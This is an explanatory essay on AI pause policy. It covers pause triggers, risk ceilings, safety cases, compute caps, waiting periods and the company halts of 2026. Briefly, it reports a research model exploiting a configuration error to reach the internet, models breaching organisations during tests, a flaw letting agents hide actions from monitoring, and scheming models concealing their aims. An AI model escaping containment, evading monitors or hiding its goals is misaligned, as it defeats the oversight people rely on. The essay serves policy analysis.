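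Gan also cites Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), who study how to adopt a technology while society is still learning about its harms. Limited use can reveal problems while keeping the damage small, which is an argument for going slowly rather than stopping. This argument is strong for harms that show up early and that people can repair, but much weaker for an irreversible loss of control, because the first clear evidence might be the catastrophe itself.

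### Triggers

A trigger is an observation, agreed in advance, that starts a pause. In 2023 Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, proposed a scheme in which one company's bad test result would stop work at all of them. It has five steps:

1. Developers or outside auditors test frontier models for dangerous abilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it. The developer also stops developing and releasing similar models, restricts access to similar ones already in use, and publishes no related research.
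3. Other developers learn of the failure and do the same with their own similar models.
4. The developer contains the model, works out why it failed and adds safeguards.
5. The developers resume only when they reach certain safety thresholds.

The second step means participants could not openly release frontier model weights, since nobody can restrict access to a model people have already downloaded.

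Alaga and Schuett don't specify the most important settings: what counts as failing, which models count as similar, and how safe is safe enough to resume. They do suggest making the standard for resuming stricter than the standard for avoiding a pause, perhaps by requiring harder and more varied tests. Otherwise a developer could train a model until it barely passed the test it had just failed.

The standard for failure is difficult to set because a pause is so disruptive. Suppose developers finish 20 frontier models in a year, and one is dangerous enough to justify stopping everyone. A test that flags 90% of dangerous models and 10% of harmless ones would trigger an average of 2.8 pauses a year, 1.9 of them needless. If the industry required stronger evidence of danger, so that the test flagged only 2% of harmless models, it might also catch only 60% of dangerous ones. There would then be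 about one pause a year, but a 40% chance of missing the dangerous model.

Agreement on the principle doesn't help much in deciding when to pause. Alaga and Schuett cite a survey of 51 experts in which 93% thought companies should pause development if they find sufficiently dangerous capabilities. Those experts could still disagree about whether any actual model's capabilities are dangerous enough.

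The scheme could rely on public pressure, a contract between developers, a single auditor who tests everyone's models, or law. Alaga and Schuett find the shared auditor particularly promising, as a compromise between what would work well and what might happen. They doubt that companies would sign a binding contract with each other, which some lawyers worry would break competition law. A company could also decide that paying the contractual penalty was cheaper than stopping. And if developers used several auditors, a developer that was behind might want to trigger a pause to catch up.

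Whether a coordinated scheme would have forced a pause over GPT-6 Astra depends on how the scheme defined a failed test. OpenAI judged that the model had reached the company's Critical level in hacking, strengthened the protections and released it. If a Critical rating alone had counted as a failure, OpenAI would have had to withhold Astra, and Anthropic and Google would have had to stop work on similar models and restrict the ones they were already selling. If a Critical model had failed only when it lacked adequate safeguards, nobody would have had to stop, provided the auditor accepted OpenAI's safeguards.

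A company can also set its own trigger for pausing, but it can later remove it. Anthropic once pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that it dropped this pledge in February 2026 and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The change has some justification, because a company that stops alone while its rivals are close behind may lose its influence without making anyone safer. But the race is usually close, so the new version excuses Anthropic from pausing in the situation it is most likely to face. Tech Trenches used the phrase "a pledge that never has to be kept" to describe a later Anthropic pledge to slow down if every rival did too.

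Amodei wrote in his November essay, quoted by Lifland, that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that building AI safely was impossible. This is a kind of trigger, but it depends on what the company believes, so nobody outside could tell whether the condition had been met.

### Risk ceilings

A trigger based on ability could force a pause even when a model is safe to run. A risk ceiling limits the danger directly. The AI Futures Project gives the example of capping the existential risk from each frontier company at 1% a month, as estimated by outside assessors. A company near its cap would have to slow down or add safeguards.

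Gan asks whether a government could promise both to keep such a ceiling and not to fall too far behind a rival. His ceiling is a hazard of about 1.6% a month for each of three companies, or 0.0492 a month combined. Development at full speed exceeds this ceiling in month 13.1 of the takeoff period. Under his deadline, no level of capability may arrive more than 12 months later than it would at full speed, because a rival could overtake the leader at any level, not only the last.

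The test takes a few lines of arithmetic:

- To meet the ceiling, the final model's hazard has to fall by the factor of 57 calculated earlier. With all its computing power in safety research, the lab would halve the hazard every 2.9 months, so it would need ln(57)/0.236, or at least 17.2 months.
- Full-speed development takes 18 months and the deadline allows 12 more, so the lab has 30.
- If safety research were less than 17.2/30 ≈ 0.57 times as productive as Gan assumes, even 30 months of nothing else would be too short.

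Below 0.57, no rule can provide both guarantees. Reordering the work doesn't help, because there isn't enough time to learn what the final model requires.

Gan offers a plan that keeps the lab under the ceiling if productivity is above 0.69. The lab does only safety research for a year. Its computing power grows fourfold in that time, so it can then repeat the normal course of development with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use the rest for safety. It reaches each level of capability exactly a year late. The plan leaves an 8% probability of catastrophe if productivity is exactly 0.69, and 2% if productivity is what Gan assumes.

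Between 0.57 and 0.69 the question is open. Gan has neither found a rule that works nor shown that none exists.

The plan leaves customers with no AI services for 30 months. Gan puts the loss at only 13% of the value of five years of services, because customers get everything back afterwards. Still, it is hard to imagine a government imposing this on the companies that sell those services or the people who depend on them. A gentler version leaves customers most of the computing power that development doesn't need, but it works only if productivity is at least 1.08 times what Gan assumes. So the practical threshold is probably closer to 1 than to 0.69.

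Nobody knows whether the true values fall above or below any of these thresholds. Amodei's and Lifland's views of how long safety will take could reflect a fourfold difference in productivity, which is much larger than the gap between "impossible" and "possible" in Gan's scenario. If productivity were a quarter of what Gan assumes, a lab that slowed down just enough to respect the ceiling would finish 52 months late. A government that had promised to keep both its ceiling and its lead would then have to give up one of them.

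The answer also depends on how dangerous the unprotected models are. Gan lowers the ceiling in proportion when he tries smaller probabilities of catastrophe, so his thresholds don't change. But if the ceiling stays at 0.0492, people who disagree about the danger would also disagree about how hard the same law is to comply with. By the same arithmetic, someone who puts the full-speed probability at 25% instead of 75% would expect compliance to take at least 10.5 months, and someone who puts it at 5% would expect about three months.

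#### When a pause has to start to meet a ceiling

A ceiling can also narrow the choice of start dates. Gan tests this in the case most favourable to waiting, where the yield from research triples and half of early knowledge fades. The lab pauses for 12 months, shifts its research computing to safety work, and then carries on as before.

| Ceiling on the monthly hazard | Start dates that keep both promises |
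|---|---|
| 0.0492 | None |
| 0.15 | Months 13.5 to 15.8 |
| 0.30 | From month 8.5 |
| 0.50 | Any time before month 17.2 |

At 0.15, a pause works only if it starts between months 13.5 and 15.8, a window of ten weeks. Before then, the lab learns too little, and forgets too much of it, to protect the final models, and after that it has already exceeded the ceiling. The window opens more than a year after an event that people may not recognise until long afterwards.

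Starting in month 13.5, the best date inside the window, leaves a 32% probability of catastrophe. Starting in month 9.2 lowers that to 27% but exceeds the monthly ceiling near the end. The ceiling limits the danger in any single month, but it doesn't minimize the total danger. Gan's ceiling guarantees little on its own, because a lab that stayed exactly at 0.0492 for all 30 months would have a 77% chance of causing a catastrophe, slightly more than at full speed. His plans do much better because they stay far below the ceiling most of the time.

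#### Who measures the hazard

A ceiling only works if somebody can measure the hazard, and the available tests can't do that even roughly. Under Gan's formulas, if assessors underestimated the hazard by a factor of ten, they wouldn't see a full-speed lab reach the ceiling until month 17.3, instead of month 13.1. By then, the probability that the catastrophe had already happened would be 57%, up from 18% at month 13.1. If they overestimated the hazard by the same factor, they would tell the lab to slow down within the first two weeks.

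The AI Futures Project thinks a limit on risk would be ideal if somebody could run it well, but says it would rest on subjective assessments. In practice, a company would make a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that its system is safe enough. Officials would then decide whether to believe it.

The forum essay *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases* explains why such arguments are hard to win, focusing mainly on scheming, in which an AI hides its real aims from its developers. Even if there is an 80% chance that a model isn't scheming, its developer may have no good way to find out whether it is. To cut the risk from 20% to 0.25%, the developer would need evidence about 100 times as likely to appear if the model isn't scheming as if it is. A much more optimistic case in the essay still requires a factor of 13, which its author also considers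 quite difficult to reach.

This matters for ending a pause as well as for starting one. If a law allowed development to resume only after a convincing safety case at the 0.25% level, the pause might last many years even if the models had been safe all along. A law that accepted a weaker case might end the pause while there was still a one in five chance that the model was hiding something.

### Limits on computing power and waiting periods

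The AI Futures Project prefers rules that don't require anyone to estimate risk. Lifland says the group disagrees with Amodei about blocking models that reach certain capabilities without matching improvements in safety. It would rather cap the computing power that companies use for AI research. One example would reserve at least 70% of a company's computing power for customers and 25% for published safety research, leaving at most 5% for everything else, including making models more capable.

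A rule of this kind can't respond to a dangerous test result, so it seems a step back towards a fixed date. Its advantage is that officials know what they are checking. Gan compares what inspectors would have to observe under several rules. He also compares how much each rule changes the probability of catastrophe in ten versions of his scenario, which differ in how safety research works.

| Rule | What inspectors must observe | Change in the probability of catastrophe |
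|---|---|---|
| Minimum shares of computing for customers and safety | How the lab divides its computing power | Falls by 15 to 71 points |
| Early pause, with research computing moved to safety | That capability research has stopped and safety research is real | Falls by 21 to 68 points |
| Researchers may use only older models | Which model the researchers use | Between a 36-point fall and a 12-point rise |
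| Risk ceiling | The hazard itself | Between a 74-point fall and a 24-point rise |

The ceiling produces both the best and the worst result. The best result from the rules on computing power is weaker, but these rules lower the probability in every version, mainly because they move effort into safety research early. A government that doesn't know how safety research works therefore has a good reason to prefer them.

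Limits on the share of chips used for capability research have two weaknesses. First, a company can make up for a smaller share by buying more chips. Gan's version leaves 7.7% for capability research instead of the usual 50%, so a lab with 6.5 times as many chips could do as much capability research as before. At his rate of growth, it would have them in about 16 months. Second, inspectors can tell training from serving customers, but they would find it much harder to tell safety research from capability research. Teaching a model to follow instructions more reliably, for example, is arguably both.

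#### Waiting periods

Amodei's waiting period of 60 to 90 days is a version of the third rule in the table. It would give people time to study each model before that model helped build the next. He compares it to a control rod in a nuclear reactor.

The rule responds only to evidence that a stronger model exists, which is easier to establish than how dangerous the model is. It also needs no forecast of progress, because the waiting periods come more often if progress speeds up.

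Lifland likes the idea but thinks 60 to 90 days is too short, since he expects it to delay the full automation of AI research by only about two months. He expects Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining to push back full automation by just two to three days, which suggests that limiting what researchers may use has a larger effect than delaying a big training run.

Gan's results are less encouraging. Making researchers use older models slows them down most when capability is rising fastest. That happens late in the takeoff period, when the models in operation are most dangerous. If safety research achieved nothing, his version of the rule would raise the probability of catastrophe by 16.8 percentage points. But he uses a lag of 21 months, many times longer than anything Amodei proposes. He also doesn't count the chance to catch a problem before a flawed model helps design its successor,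 which is the main point of Amodei's rule.

The effect of a waiting period depends heavily on what counts as a "significantly" stronger model. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra about ten weeks apart. If the second counts, OpenAI would have to wait again before using it for research. If it doesn't, a company could avoid the rule by improving its models in small steps, and the delay could be much shorter than Lifland's two months.

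Anthropic's 14-day trial exempts alignment, security and other safety work, which is sensible because banning the use of the best model for safety research would waste the time gained. But Tech Trenches points out that the company decides which work counts as safety and that nobody outside can see which model its researchers use. The embedded evaluators Amodei wants might be able to check.

Freedom Bunker reports a different objection from Brivael Le Pogam, who thinks the regulator is the weak point. He objects that Amodei discusses aligning AI at length but never says how to align the officials who could stop it. An agency with wide discretion to extend a waiting period could favour one company, or give in to political pressure to shorten it. A fixed number of days is harder to abuse but can't be extended after a frightening test result. Amodei partly answers this by treating the federal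 rules as a minimum. According to Mowshowitz, who agrees with him, Amodei wants states to remain free to go further and companies that follow the rules to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness.

### The halts of 2026

Companies stopped parts of their work several times in 2026, which provides some evidence of what makes them stop and start again.

| Halt | What started it | Length | What ended it or will end it |
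|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August: training its latest models for release | Worry about Astra's hacking ability, weeks after the Hugging Face attack | A little over two weeks | OpenAI strengthened its controls |
| OpenAI, September: training and tool use by its most capable models | A research model got onto the internet | At most about 11 days | OpenAI overhauled its security |
| Anthropic, November: pretraining its next model | No incident | At least six weeks | Anthropic is satisfied with security and alignment |
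| Anthropic, November: general release of new frontier models | Not good enough at flagging misuse | No fixed length | Anthropic gets better at it |

The Indian Express' *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* reports the length of the August pause. OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. This pause came closest to following a trigger set in advance, because OpenAI's framework already included a Critical level and the company had just said it could not rule out that Astra had reached it.

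OpenAI ended its September pause and resumed training on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). A research model had exploited a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI barred internet access during frontier training, then had teams of AI agents try to break out of their closed environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed before it resumed training. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the escape to 2 September. The table uses the Press Trust of India's date of 20 September, which fits better with a pause that OpenAI disclosed by the 25th.

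This was a useful pause. OpenAI had a specific problem and a way to test whether it was solved, and the work took days. The pause gives us much less evidence about whether a company would stop for a year to solve a problem that nobody knows how to test for. It also shows how much the end of a pause can depend on the company's own word. METR and Redwood Research had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards. Three weeks after training resumed, the two organisations still had not verified the fixes.

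After discovering in July that its models had breached three organisations during tests, Anthropic halted outside cyber tests of its models and, for several weeks, paused some of its riskier training environments. Like OpenAI, it stopped the activity that had gone wrong and kept developing AI in other ways.

Anthropic's delay to its next pretraining run is different because no incident prompted it. Freedom Bunker reports that the company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. Tech Trenches found that Anthropic had already mentioned the delay in the prospectus it filed on 26 October, where it warned investors that safety measures could reduce its revenue and slow it down relative to competitors. A false statement in the prospectus could have legal consequences, which is some reason to believe the delay is real, but this doesn't help outsiders judge whether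 Anthropic should be satisfied in January.

Governments can also start halts. US controls on Anthropic's Fable in mid-2026 led to the suspension of Claude Fable 5. The suspension affected the use of one finished model, and Anthropic continued the line, releasing Fable 5.2 on 9 November.

No company's pause led the rest of the industry to pause. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, around the time of OpenAI's pause. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, while Anthropic was putting off its next training run. Under Alaga and Schuett's scheme, a failure at one company would have required the others to check their own models for the same problem and perhaps to stop.

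They would also have needed to hear about it quickly. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October but did not announce this until 23 October, so for three weeks anyone who relied on its public statements would have thought the pause was still in place.
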